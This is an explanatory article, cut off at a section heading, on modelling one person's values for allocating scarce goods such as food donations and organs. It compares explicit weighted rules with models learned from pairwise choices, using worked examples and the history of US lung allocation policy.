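# Eliciting a person's values for allocation decisions through explicit rules and through models learned from their choices

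## What is being modelled when we model one person's view of an allocation?

An allocation decision is a choice of which candidate receives a good that cannot go to all of them. For example, a food charity may have one carload of bread and a dozen pantries that would take it, or a transplant service may have one kidney and many patients who could use it. Most people have opinions about who should receive the good in such cases. Researchers have tried to turn one person's opinions into a procedure that can choose recipients without consulting that person each time. In the two main methods, either the person writes down a rule, or the person chooses between concrete candidates and an algorithm infers a rule that fits those choices. For the same person, the two methods often recommend different recipients.

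### Why organisations want such a model

The most obvious reason to model a person's view is the volume of decisions. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit, matches surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that can distribute it, and volunteers deliver it. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) reports that on a busy day each dispatcher had to place more than 100 donations by hand. Dispatchers often made the convenient choice, and 20% of the recipient organisations ended up with 70% of the donations. No single match matters much, but together they determine which neighbourhoods the food reaches. A model of somebody's considered view could rank the recipients in the same way for every donation, from the first to the hundredth.

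A model can also stand in for a person in a vote. In the food project, each participant's model ranked the possible recipients of a donation, and a voting rule combined the rankings, so participants had a say in thousands of decisions they would never see. Computer scientists use the term virtual democracy for systems that predict each stakeholder's preferences and then aggregate the predictions. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) lists autonomous vehicles, food rescue and kidney exchange as fields where researchers have tried this. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) tests whether agents built on language models can predict a citizen's preferences on policy proposals that the citizen never evaluated.

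A vote cast by a model of a person is only as reliable as the model. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) used data from the Moral Machine, a large online survey of dilemmas involving self-driving cars. Each respondent had answered only 13 comparisons, too few to model any one of them accurately. The experiment therefore used models of whole countries as its voters, so the votes did not represent any particular person's view.

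Other organisations ask for people's views to help them write a policy. In early 2022 the network that runs organ allocation in the United States asked the transplant community how a future kidney policy should rank patients. In *Continuous Distribution of Kidneys Winter 2022 Prioritization Exercise*, Larkin (2022) reports that 431 participants compared short patient profiles two at a time, each profile standing for one consideration, and rated the difference in importance from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). The ratings were converted into weights for the committee drafting the policy. Medical urgency, represented by a patient with no access to dialysis, ranked highest, and being a short drive from the donor hospital ranked lowest. About 65% of the participants were transplant hospital professionals, and Larkin reminds the committees that the exercise was not a public opinion survey.

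These uses require different levels of fidelity. A committee can review a set of weights and overrule one that looks odd. If a model's ranking goes straight into a vote, there may be nobody to notice that the person would have disagreed.

A more ambitious hope is that a model might apply a person's values more consistently than the person does. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) notes that proponents expect such models to reduce the effects of human cognitive limits, in addition to offering gains in scale and the chance to fit a system to an individual's values. A model can improve on the person's consistency in this way only if it has learned their values and not their lapses, and the two are harder to tell apart than they might seem.

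### Features, weights, scores and decision rules

A *case* is one concrete allocation decision, together with the recorded facts about its candidates. A *feature* is a recorded fact that may count for or against a candidate. In the food project, the features included travel time from the donor, the poverty rate of the district a recipient serves, the number of its clients and the weeks since its last donation. Lee and colleagues left out addresses and types of organisation because these could hint at the clients' race, gender or age and draw biased answers. So researchers make some of the moral judgements before the person whose view they are modelling answers any questions.

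Next, each feature needs a scale, and scales carry value judgments too. Temple (2025), in *Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025*, describes the distance scale that the US kidney committee had drafted for its new policy, which was still unfinished. A candidate within 50 nautical miles of the donor hospital gets all the points available for proximity. The share falls to 85% at 250 miles, drops steeply to 25% at 500, and then declines slowly towards zero. Someone who thinks every mile should matter equally disagrees with that scale, however much importance they attach to distance overall.

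A *weight* is the number that says how much a feature adds to a candidate's score. The US lung allocation system already uses explicit weights that add up to about 100. The *Guide to Calculating Lung Composite Allocation Score* from HRSA, the federal agency responsible for the transplant network, lists a weight of 18.8889 for having joined the list before turning 18. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives 23.61% of the available points to a candidate's expected survival over one year on the waiting list, and the same share to expected survival over the five years after a transplant. Setting these shares equal is one answer to the old dispute over whether to help the patients in most danger or those who would gain the most years.

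The *score* is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. With two features it looks like this:

score = (weight of feature 1 × value of feature 1) + (weight of feature 2 × value of feature 2)

You can't interpret a weight without knowing the scale of the feature it applies to. If someone records travel time in hours instead of minutes, its weight has to be sixty times larger to produce the same decisions. "She gives travel time a weight of 5" is therefore incomplete without the unit, and anyone comparing the weights in two models of the same person has to put the features on the same scale first.

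Finally, a *decision rule* is any procedure that selects a recipient in every possible case. The lung system roughly follows the rule "the highest score wins", since HRSA explains that the candidates with the most points for a given donor get the first offers. A lottery among the candidates or "whoever has waited longest" would also be a decision rule, even though neither uses scores. The older US kidney system sorts patients into classes and always places everyone in a higher class ahead of everyone in a lower one. The planned points system would remove those hard boundaries, so that a long wait or a difficult biological match could make up for a shortfall elsewhere.

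Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, formally define a decision rule as a function that assigns each possible input of a decision task one of the outputs permitted for that input. For an allocation, the input is the goods on offer and the possible recipients, and the output is an assignment of goods to recipients.

The number of such functions grows very quickly with the number of cases. If every case is a choice between two candidates, 10 different cases allow 2^10, or 1,024, functions, and 20 cases allow more than a million. Nobody can look through them all and pick the one they prefer. Considering only functions defined by a handful of weights makes the search manageable, but it excludes in advance every function that no set of weights can express.

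### Wanting a thing and judging who ought to have it

The director of a food pantry may want the next donation for the pantry's own clients and still think a poorer pantry across town ought to get it. A simple question like "which recipient do you prefer?" can elicit either what the director wants for their own side or what they think would be right.

BLTC Research's reference entry *Preference* summarises a related distinction from Ronald Dworkin's *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977). Dworkin calls a person's preferences about what they do or get *personal*, and their preferences about what other people do or get *external*. He argues that when a society adds up preferences to decide how to distribute goods, it should ignore the external ones, since otherwise some people's interests count twice.

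Dworkin's argument is about adding up people's satisfactions, so it doesn't count against collecting their views on who should get a kidney, although at face value it seems to. A person who helps design an allocation rule isn't asking for their own satisfaction to be counted; their role is closer to a juror's. Dworkin's worry still applies to the content of their answers, because favouritism towards friends and spite are both external preferences, and neither is a judgment about what anyone ought to receive.

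In a long tradition of thought, a person's preference between allocations counts as a moral judgement if it is impartial. *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics* (Mongin, 2001) reconstructs two well-known attempts to make that idea precise, by the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi. In Vickrey's version, a person compares two distributions of income as if they had an equal chance of landing in each position. If three people could have incomes of 90, 10 and 10, or 40 each, the one who stands to get 90 has a personal preference for the first arrangement. With a one-in-three chance of each position, that person would choose the second even if they didn't mind risk, because the first is worth about 37 on average and the second is worth 40 for certain. The same person can therefore rank the same incomes differently depending on which question they are asked.

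For Harsanyi, the moral point of view is that of a "sympathetic but impartial observer", who has to judge each position by the tastes of the person in it. Mongin agrees that Vickrey's observer, who judges everyone's position by their own tastes, is not impartial enough to ground a moral judgment. But he also concludes that impartiality alone is not enough to establish utilitarianism. Nor is it enough to settle how to allocate bread. Impartiality rules out some reasons, such as "that pantry is mine", but it doesn't determine how much a half-hour drive should count against a district's poverty. Two impartial people can weigh those differently, and a model of an individual's view is supposed to capture this remaining disagreement.

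From here on, the subject is the second attitude, a person's judgment about who ought to receive something. In practice, no data set captures only this judgment. Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the public about how kidneys ought to be allocated, whether or not they had any experience of the matter. The food project, by contrast, recruited people with a stake in the outcome, including volunteer drivers. A volunteer who consistently favours nearby recipients may believe that the charity should protect volunteers' time because it is scarce, or may dislike long drives. Both motives produce the same choices, so an algorithm trained only on the choices will give distance the same weight in either case.

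### Two ways to represent the same view

An *explicit-rule model* is a decision rule that the person states directly. They might give points to each feature, set a threshold ("no trips over 45 minutes"), or put some considerations strictly ahead of others. They decide what counts and by how much while thinking about recipients in general, not a particular pantry. They can then read the rule back, defend it and change it.

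A *comparison model* starts with a person's choices. The person sees pairs of candidates, described by their features, and picks who in each pair should get the good. An algorithm looks for the feature weights that best reproduce these choices and applies them to candidates the person has never seen. The person never has to state a principle or assign a number, and may be surprised by the weights.

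Explicit rules and learned models both represent a person's view, and they can misrepresent it in different ways. Keswani and colleagues distinguish whether a model reaches the same verdicts as the person, which is what most earlier work had checked, from whether it reaches them by a similar process. Half of their interviewees described thresholds or other non-linear ways of counting a feature. A plain weighted sum doesn't contain these, even if it agrees with the person most of the time. For Flanigan and Si, a person's views are ultimately about how the decision rule behaves as a whole, and a choice in a single case is only evidence about those views.

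### Recipients A and B

One invented case serves as the example throughout. A donor calls with a carload of food that two organisations could use. Recipient A is 10 minutes away, in a district with a poverty rate of 15%. Recipient B is 30 minutes away, in a district with a poverty rate of 45%. These figures fall within the ranges in the food project, where travel times ran from 0 to 60 minutes or more and poverty rates from 0 to 60%, with an average of 23%. The conflict between distance and need also comes from that project. Lee and colleagues point out that donors are often in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest recipient spares the volunteers a longer trip but tends to favour neighbourhoods that need it less.

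To compare minutes with percentages, we put both features on a scale from 0 to 1, where a higher number means a stronger claim to the food. Closeness is (60 minus minutes) divided by 60, with anything over an hour counting as 60 minutes. Poverty is the poverty rate divided by 60%.

| | Travel time | Poverty rate | Closeness | Poverty, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient A | 10 minutes | 15% | 0.83 | 0.25 |
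| Recipient B | 30 minutes | 45% | 0.50 | 0.75 |

A leads on closeness by 0.33 and B leads on poverty by 0.50. If the two features are weighted equally, B wins by 1.25 to 1.08. For A to win, closeness has to weigh more than one and a half times as much as poverty, because 0.33 × 1.5 is 0.50. With weights that add up to 1, A and B tie when closeness has a weight of 0.6 and poverty 0.4. Any weighted-sum model of a person's view, wherever its weights come from, favours A if closeness weighs more than 0.6, B if it weighs less, and neither if it weighs exactly 0.6.

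If we build both models for one person, the rule they write will select B, while the comparison model fitted to their choices will select A. The arithmetic is correct in both cases, and the person was sincere both times. Below, we explain how this can happen and what to make of it when there is only one carload of food to send.

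## How does a person write their values as an explicit rule?

The simplest explicit rule gives each feature a maximum number of points. Suppose someone decides that closeness should earn a recipient up to 10 points and poverty up to 20. Recipient A gets 8.3 points for closeness and 5 for poverty, for a total of 13.3. Recipient B gets 5 and 15, for a total of 20, so the food goes to B.

These two numbers commit the person to an exchange rate. An hour of travel is worth 10 points and 60 percentage points of poverty are worth 20, so one percentage point of poverty makes up for two minutes of driving. Someone who wrote "10 and 20" because poverty seemed about twice as important may never have had that rate in mind, so working it out is a good way to check the points. At this rate, 10 extra percentage points of poverty would make up for B's extra 20 minutes of driving, and B has 30 more than A.

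### Rules that a plain weighted sum cannot reproduce

A plain weighted sum gives every extra minute the same weight, whether it is the fifth or the fiftieth, and whatever the other features are. A person who writes their own rule can drop either assumption.

One way is to use a step function, which gives points by band, such as 10 points for trips under 20 minutes, 6 for trips of 20 to 40 minutes and none for longer trips. This suits someone who thinks volunteers won't mind whether a trip takes 5 minutes or 15, but will mind whether it takes 35 or 45. A plain weighted sum has to give the same weight to both ten-minute differences. The drawback of a step function is that the score jumps at the edge of each band. A recipient 39 minutes away gets 6 points more than one 41 minutes away, which is as much as a difference of 18 percentage points in poverty adds under the rule above. The draft distance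 scale for US kidneys avoids such jumps by using a curve.

A threshold can also rule candidates out altogether, such as "No trips over 45 minutes, and among the rest, choose the poorest district." No pair of weights on travel time and poverty reproduces this rule. Two minutes of travel would have to outweigh a 60-point difference in poverty for a recipient 44 minutes away with no poverty to beat one 46 minutes away with 60% poverty. Thirty minutes would then outweigh any difference in poverty, so a recipient 10 minutes away would always beat one 40 minutes away, even when the person's rule favors the one 40 minutes away because that district is poorer.

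Cut-offs need a fallback, because this rule selects nobody if every recipient is more than 45 minutes away. The number chosen for a cut-off can also be hard to defend. In *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (2021), the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs organ allocation in the United States, asked the public whether a score of 28 was "the right cut-off" in its rules for allocating several organs together.

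Some people think one consideration should always come before another. They can write this as a strict priority order, or *lexicographic* rule, which works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Under "poorest district first, then shortest trip", B ranks above A, and it still would if B were an hour away and A were next door.

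A weighted sum can reproduce this strict priority of poverty over travel time only if the records are coarse. If the charity rounds poverty to whole percentage points and travel to whole minutes, it can assign 61 points per percentage point and one point per minute, because even a 60-minute advantage is then worth less than one percentage point. This fails if the charity starts recording tenths of a percentage point. A tenth is worth only 6.1 points, so a recipient 7 minutes nearer can rank above a slightly poorer one.

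Few people want a tenth of a percentage point in poverty rate to decide who gets the food, so a natural fix is to treat rates less than 5 points apart as tied and choose the nearer recipient. This can fail with three recipients. Suppose C has 20% poverty and is 10 minutes away, D has 24% and is 20 minutes away, and E has 28% and is 30 minutes away. C beats D because their poverty rates count as tied and C is nearer. D beats E for the same reason. But E beats C because its poverty rate is 8 points higher, which is too large a gap to count as a tie. When all three want the food, each loses to one of the others, so the rule has no winner. Fixed bands (20 to 25%, 25 to 30%) would prevent this cycle, but a tenth of a point could again decide the outcome between two recipients on either side of a band's edge.

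Exceptions make the weight of one feature depend on another fact. For example, someone may think distance matters much more when the food is hot. Adding points for hot food to a weighted sum wouldn't change who wins, because A and B are competing for the same food, so both would get them. The person has to write a condition instead: "If the food is hot, closeness earns up to 40 points." A then wins a hot meal by 38.3 to 35, while B still wins the tins.

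Nobody can list every exception in advance, so some rules leave unusual cases to people. US transplant hospitals can ask to change a lung patient's priority if they think the patient's score doesn't reflect how urgent the case is. A review board approves or denies each request (OPTN, 2022). Such exceptions make a rule more flexible, but a computer can no longer apply all of it.

### Three ways of arriving at the weights

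The quickest method is direct point allocation, where the person divides a fixed total, such as 100 points, among the features. The task does not remind them that a feature's weight depends on its range.

Swing weighting asks a person to compare changes across each feature's full range. The person imagines a recipient with the worst value on every feature, who lives an hour away in a district with no poverty, and chooses one feature to move from worst to best. If they choose poverty, the swing from 0 to 60% gets 100 points. They then score the swing from an hour away to next door relative to that. If they give it 50, dividing each score by the total gives weights of 0.67 and 0.33, the same proportions as 20 and 10.

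If the charity stops delivering to anyone over 30 minutes away, the swing in closeness covers half as many minutes. A person whose views haven't changed should then give it 25 points instead of 50, and the weights become 0.8 and 0.2. People often adjust too little when a range changes, but they can at least see the range in the question.

The analytic hierarchy process, which the mathematician Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, asks about criteria two at a time. The person says which of the two is more important and by how much, on the same 1-to-9 scale as in the US kidney exercise. Take three criteria for the food charity: poverty, closeness and the weeks since a recipient's last donation. Suppose the person rates poverty 2 against closeness, closeness 2 against weeks, and poverty 3 against weeks. The answers go into a matrix, with the reciprocals below the diagonal:

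| | Poverty | Closeness | Weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Closeness | 1/2 | 1 | 2 |
| Weeks | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

To get the weights, multiply the numbers in each row and take the cube root. The products are 6, 1 and 1/6, and the cube roots are 1.82, 1 and 0.55. Dividing each by their sum, 3.37, gives weights of 0.54 for poverty, 0.30 for closeness and 0.16 for weeks. (Saaty's general method uses the matrix's principal eigenvector, which gives the same weights when there are three criteria.)

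The three answers are slightly inconsistent. If poverty is twice as important as closeness, and closeness twice as important as weeks, poverty should be four times as important as weeks, but the person said three. The consistency ratio measures the size of such mismatches. Multiplying the matrix by the column of weights gives three new numbers, each about 3.009 times the corresponding weight. With perfectly consistent answers, the factor would be exactly 3, the number of criteria. The consistency index is the excess over 3 divided by one less than the number of criteria, which is 0.009 / 2, or about 0.0046. Saaty compares this with the average index of matrices filled in at random, which is 0.58 for three criteria. The ratio here is 0.0046 / 0.58, or 0.008, far below the usual limit of 0.10.

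If the last answer changes so that weeks are twice as important as poverty, the person's answers form a cycle. The entries in each row then multiply to 1, so each criterion gets a weight of one third. Equal weights look like a considered judgment that all three criteria matter equally, although the person never called any two of them equal. The consistency ratio of 0.43 shows that the answers are inconsistent.

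A low ratio shows only that the person's answers agree with each other. The person compares "poverty" with "closeness" in the abstract, without seeing A, B or any other concrete candidate. They may have been thinking of the gap between a rich suburb and the poorest district in the city, or between two ordinary neighbourhoods. The formula applies their answer to the full scale in either case.

### How the United States wrote its lung score

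OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process when it replaced its lung policy. In 2018 its board had decided to allocate all organs by a single score instead of by classes of patients, a framework it calls continuous distribution, and lungs came first. The resulting rule is an institution's, but an individual would go through the same steps, and the documents show what happened to the stated weights at each step.

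OPTN began with the weights implicit in the old policy. *A revealed preference analysis to develop composite scores approximating lung allocation policy* (Stewart, Wood and colleagues, 2021) fitted a points system to the old rules' rankings of patients. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that this kind of analysis gave distance 81% of the total weight, a figure that comes from comparing a patient at the donor hospital with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Over more plausible distances, the weight was far lower but still the largest. The 81% therefore reflects the range of distances compared as much as the priorities of the people who wrote the policy.

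From August to October 2020, OPTN asked the transplant community to compare six attributes in pairs and rate how much more influence one should have than the other. Of the 196 people who took part, 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients. The average participant took eight minutes, or about half a minute per comparison. The members of OPTN's lung committee also did the exercise. After seeing the community's results, they met to discuss their different perspectives and then retook it.

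The table shows the resulting weights, as percentages, next to those in the actual policy. The community's figures count six demographic groups equally.

| Attribute | Community, 2020 | Lung committee, 2020 | Policy from March 2023 | Policy from May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival without a transplant) | 18 | 27 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 19 | 10 | 25 | 23.6 |
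| Biology that makes a match hard to find | 18 | 19 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Being under 18 | 22 | 26 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Having once donated an organ | 11 | 9 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Placement efficiency (mainly distance) | 10 | 9 | 10 | 15 |

(Alcorn's own table has 10 for the committee's weight on biology, apparently a misprint. The column would then add up to 91, and his division of the committee's weights into 54% equity and 46% utility requires 19.)

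The weights in the final policy are similar to the stated weights but don't match them. Survival after a transplant has two and a half times the weight the committee gave it, and past donors have about half the weight either group gave them. The survival measure also changed. Participants had weighed a patient's chance of surviving for one year after the transplant, and some commented that one year was too short. The policy counts survival over five years, so the community's 19% weight was for a different measure.

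The committee set the weight for placement efficiency at 10%, exactly the community's figure, but based its choice on an analysis of the trade-off between deaths and transport distance. *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy* (Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues, 2023) describes the tool used. The user sets targets, such as the fewest possible deaths with a median transport distance of no more than 200 nautical miles, and an algorithm looks for the weights that come closest to meeting them. In one demonstration it found weights that cut simulated deaths from 1,077 to 932. When the team varied the distance limit, they found that lowering the weight below about 10% made lungs travel further while hardly any more patients survived, and that deaths rose quickly when the weight went above that level. The committee also kept the weight for blood type at 5%, partly because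 simulations showed that a much larger one could widen the gaps between blood groups.

The stated weights therefore informed the policy but didn't settle it. *Negotiating Values* (2025), a book about changes in US organ allocation, describes the weights as having become "design features" in an optimisation exercise, more than statements of values. Papalexopoulos and colleagues consider this an advantage because they think people find outcomes easier to debate than weights. They have a point, but using weights this way changes what they mean. The 10% is a setting that produces an acceptable balance of deaths and miles, and shouldn't be read as a measure of how much anybody cares about distance.

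The latest change shows even more plainly that the weight on distance can rise without anyone deciding that distance matters more. HRSA found that more lungs had been going to patients out of ranked order since the new score was introduced. In November 2025 OPTN's board voted 30 to 2 to raise the weight on placement efficiency, which reflects distance, by half to 15% and shrink the other weights in proportion. OPTN's *Board of Directors Meeting Summary* (2025) records that the lung committee was unanimously uncomfortable with changing the system, partly because the problem was already receding. The committee still backed this option 9 to 0, with 3 abstentions, in case the board insisted on acting at once. The new weights were in force by May 2026 and lapse after twelve months unless the board adopts them permanently.

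Lungs are still the only organ with such a score. OPTN ran similar exercises for kidneys, pancreases and hearts. At a meeting in May 2024, members of the heart committee were surprised that participants gave so much weight to past donors and so little to survival after a transplant, and the chair reminded them that the committee was "ultimately responsible" for the weights. For kidneys, *Modernizing the Design Process for US Organ Allocation Policy* presents results from 50,000 simulated policies and singles out four that balance the objectives differently. But HRSA's *A Year in Review* (2026) reports that the agency ordered a pause in this work until OPTN had dealt with the out-of-order allocations. In October 2026, *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization* (Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues, 2026) still described a heart score as under consideration, and proposed asking people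 about the results of whole policies instead of attributes.

### What the person has to do, and what they get for it

Writing a rule is hard. The person has to choose the features and their scales, decide how much of one thing is worth how much of another, even for things as different as minutes and poverty, and settle cases they have never encountered. Lee and colleagues note that even people who fully agree on moral principles tend to disagree about the thresholds and trade-offs that an algorithm needs. Experts have difficulty too. ISHLT (2024), the international society of heart and lung transplant specialists, supported the heart exercise's priorities with a few exceptions, but told OPTN that it could not say much about the framework without seeing how the points were divided, and that it also wanted real-world examples.

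A well-intentioned rule can also have side effects that are not visible in its weights. In a public comment to HRSA, Neeraj Sinha recalls that patients with blood type O unexpectedly received fewer transplants after the lung score took effect, and that OPTN had to rescale their points within months.

In return, the person controls which features count. If they think a pantry's religious affiliation should make no difference, they can leave it out of the rule, and it stays out even if it influenced their past choices. But a feature they keep may be closely related to one they leave out. In another comment to HRSA, two directors of the lung transplant programme at Tampa General Hospital argue that older patients with scarred lungs often score lower because the formula puts so much weight on predicted long-term survival. A person who wants age to play no part therefore also has to check whether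 the features they keep are related to age.

Writing an explicit rule also gives people reasons that others can check. B scores 6.7 points higher than A because its poverty rate, which is 30 percentage points higher, adds 10 points, and its 20 extra minutes of driving subtract 3.3. A volunteer who thinks this makes drivers travel too far can dispute the rate of two minutes per percentage point and propose another. At half a minute per percentage point, A would get the food.

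## How is a model learned from one person's choices between cases?

An algorithm builds a comparison model from a person's answers to a few dozen "A or B?" questions by finding the weights that would make those answers most probable.

The statistics behind this date back to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone published a "law of comparative judgment". Frederick Mosteller developed it in 1951, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a closely related model in 1952. These methods have only recently been applied to moral choices. In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and others fitted Thurstone's model to answers from the Moral Machine, and Lee and colleagues then used the same approach with the participants in the food project.

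### From scores to probabilities

People sometimes answer the same question differently on different days, so "the highest score wins" can't describe their choices exactly. A *random utility model* allows for this by adding noise. Each candidate has a score plus a random amount, drawn afresh for every question, and the person picks the higher total. Write a for A's score and b for B's. The person picks A if

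a + noise of A > b + noise of B

or, rearranged, if

noise of B − noise of A < a − b

The probability of picking A is therefore the probability that the difference between two random amounts is smaller than the gap between the scores. To calculate it, we only need to know how the noise is distributed.

The Thurstone-Mosteller model uses normal noise, the familiar bell curve. If each candidate's noise has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between two independent draws is also normal, with a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and so a standard deviation of √2. This gives

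P(A) = Φ((a − b) / √2)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

The Bradley-Terry model can be derived from Gumbel noise, as Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, point out. The Gumbel distribution is a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side, and the probability of a value below x is exp(−e^(−x)). For every total t that A might reach, we multiply its density by the probability that B's total is lower, and integrate over t:

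P(A) = ∫ e^(−(t−a)) · exp(−e^(−(t−a))) · exp(−e^(−(t−b))) dt

The last two factors combine into exp(−e^(−t)(e^a + e^b)). Substituting u = e^(−t) turns this into an easy integral from 0 to infinity:

P(A) = ∫ e^a · exp(−u(e^a + e^b)) du = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a−b)))

Suppose an algorithm has learned a weight of 3 for closeness and 1 for poverty. Recipient A scores 3 × 0.83 + 0.25 = 2.75, and B scores 3 × 0.50 + 0.75 = 2.25. The gap is 0.5, so the person picks A with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) = 0.62 under Bradley-Terry and Φ(0.5 / 1.41) = 0.64 under Thurstone-Mosteller. The second probability is higher mainly because Bradley-Terry's standard Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of 1.28, compared with 1 for Thurstone-Mosteller's normal noise. Normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.28 would give 0.61, so the shape of the noise hardly matters here.

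In both models, gaps between scores also add up, so the probabilities for A over B and B over C determine the probability for A over C. Suppose the first two are both 0.62. Under Bradley-Terry, each corresponds to a gap of about 0.5, so the gap between A and C is about 1, and the person picks A over C with a probability of about 0.73.

### How fitting adjusts the weights

For each choice, subtract the rejected candidate's features from the chosen candidate's, and call the result d. With weights w, the Bradley-Terry probability of that choice is p = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·d)), where w·d is the sum of each weight times the corresponding difference. The *likelihood* of a set of choices is the product of these probabilities, and fitting means finding the weights that make it as large as possible. Algorithms work with its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum:

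log-likelihood = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ

The slope of this sum with respect to the weight of one feature is

(1 − p₁)d₁ + (1 − p₂)d₂ + … + (1 − pₙ)dₙ

where each d is now the difference on that feature alone. Every choice thus pushes the weight up if the chosen candidate was ahead on the feature, and down if it was behind. The push is stronger when the current weights made the choice improbable. The algorithm starts somewhere, often with all weights at zero, and takes small steps in the direction of the slope until the pushes cancel out.

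Eight invented choices, each between two recipients, illustrate this. In four of them, the recipients' districts are equally poor and one recipient is 20 minutes nearer, a difference of 1/3 on the closeness scale. The person picks the nearer recipient in three of these four choices. In the other four, the distances are equal, and one district has a poverty rate of 60% and the other 0%, a difference of 1 on the poverty scale. The person picks the recipient in the poorer district three times.

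With all weights at zero, every choice has a probability of 0.5. The slope for closeness is (3 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5) × 1/3 = 0.33, and the slope for poverty is 1, so both weights rise. They stop rising when the model gives the option chosen more often a probability of 3/4, since 3 × 1/4 = 1 × 3/4. That requires a score gap of log 3, or 1.10. A closeness difference of 1/3 produces this gap if the weight is 3.3, and a poverty difference of 1 produces it if the weight is 1.1. If there were 15 pairs of each kind and the person made the more common choice in 11 of each 15, the weights would be 3.0 for closeness and 1.0 for poverty.

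The weight for closeness is three times the weight for poverty because 20 minutes of driving affected this person's choices as much as 60 percentage points of poverty. One minute therefore makes up for three percentage points. Under the rule of 10 points for closeness and 20 for poverty, one minute made up for only half a percentage point.

If the person had picked the nearer recipient all four times, no weight for closeness would fit best, because a larger one would always fit slightly better. Software usually prevents this by penalizing large weights.

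### What the choices leave open

We can infer weights from choices only relative to the noise, because doubling both the weights and the noise leaves every probability the same. By convention, the noise has a fixed size, so larger weights overall mean more consistent choices. Someone with weights of 30 and 10 has the same priorities as someone with 3 and 1, but would pick A over B 99% of the time instead of 62%. Flanigan and Si therefore treat two models as indistinguishable if they differ only in the overall size of their weights.

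We therefore have to rescale the weights to add up to 1 before comparing a learned model with a written rule. The learned weights become 0.75 for closeness and 0.25 for poverty, and the written rule's become 0.33 and 0.67. A and B tie when the closeness weight is 0.6. The learned closeness weight is above 0.6 and the written rule's is below it, so the two models send the food to different places.

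When the charity uses the learned model, it normally drops the noise and gives the food to the recipient with the higher score. A then gets the food every time, although this person would have picked B in 38 cases out of 100.

Correlated features cause a different ambiguity. Suppose we add household income as a feature, scaled so that lower incomes count for more, and in every pair the poorer district leads by the same amount on income as on poverty. A weight of 1 on poverty and 0 on income fits as well as 0 and 1, or a half each. The choices determine the sum of the two weights, but not how to divide it. In real data the overlap is rarely perfect, but the division is still imprecise, and changing a few answers can shift it a lot. Predictions suffer only when a new candidate breaks the pattern, such as a district with a high median income and many poor residents.

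Researchers can reduce the problem by inventing candidates whose features vary independently. This is one reason to ask about hypothetical pairs instead of using an organisation's past decisions. In the food project's records, nearer recipients would tend to be in wealthier areas, so distance and need would overlap. But varying features independently also produces candidates who could hardly exist. Lee and colleagues generated pairs at random and excluded improbable combinations, such as very high income with very high poverty. This made the cases more believable but left some overlap between income and poverty.

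### How many answers are enough?

Eight answers are far too few to estimate the weights reliably. If the person had changed one answer about distance, the split would have been two and two, and the weight for closeness would have been zero.

Suppose a person's true weights are 3 and 1, and we ask 50 questions, 25 of each of the same two kinds. The standard error is then about 1.4 for the closeness weight and 0.45 for the poverty weight, nearly half of each weight. Roughly one time in six, the fitted model would put B ahead of A. With 100 answers, this falls to about one in twelve. So when a learned model disagrees with a person's written rule about a close case, sampling error is a possible explanation.

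How many questions we need also depends on whether we want to interpret the weights or only use the decisions. Flanigan and Si simulated people choosing among candidates with five features, using the standard Bradley-Terry model and well-chosen questions. After 25 questions, the learned rules lost only about 1% of the value at stake in a typical decision. After 100 questions, the errors in the five weights still added up to 0.16, on a scale where the weights sum to 1. The simulated people were also more consistent than the person in our example. On our scale, their weights would add up to 10, while that person's add up to 4.

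Flanigan and Si consider a few tens of questions per person realistic, and recent studies vary around that number. Zilberstein and colleagues asked 26 people to compare the results of entire policies for allocating hearts, and needed about 40 questions per person (from 17 to 74) to learn six weights. People who gave up did so after about eight questions. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) fits a 15-dimensional version of the Bradley-Terry model to the answers of each of 2,387 people who compared texts, and includes anyone who gave at least 20 answers. Twenty answers can give only a rough estimate of a person's 15 weights. For the Moral Machine, the same study uses only people who gave 100 to 500 answers.

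A model with many weights and few answers to learn from can overfit, meaning that it fits accidents in the data that won't recur. It may then reproduce its training answers almost perfectly but do badly on new ones. In *Learning to Represent Individual Differences for Choice Decision Making* (2025), a study of choices between gambles, one model was correct on about 99% of its training data and considerably less of the test data.

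Researchers therefore measure *held-out accuracy*, the share of correct predictions for answers left out of the fitting. Lee and colleagues set aside 14% of the answers, which is only seven out of 50, so a single answer changes one person's accuracy by 14 percentage points. *From Weights to Words* (2026) uses the leave-one-out method, which makes fuller use of the answers. This method fits the model to all answers but one, predicts the missing answer, and repeats this for every answer.

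Small tests also exaggerate how much the models' accuracy differs between people. Zilberstein and colleagues asked each participant ten new questions and report that the models predicted 75.8% of the answers, with a standard deviation of 16.3 points between participants. If every model had the same true accuracy, tests of ten questions would produce a standard deviation of about 13.5 points by chance. The scores are therefore weak evidence of whose model was more accurate.

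### Choosing the next question

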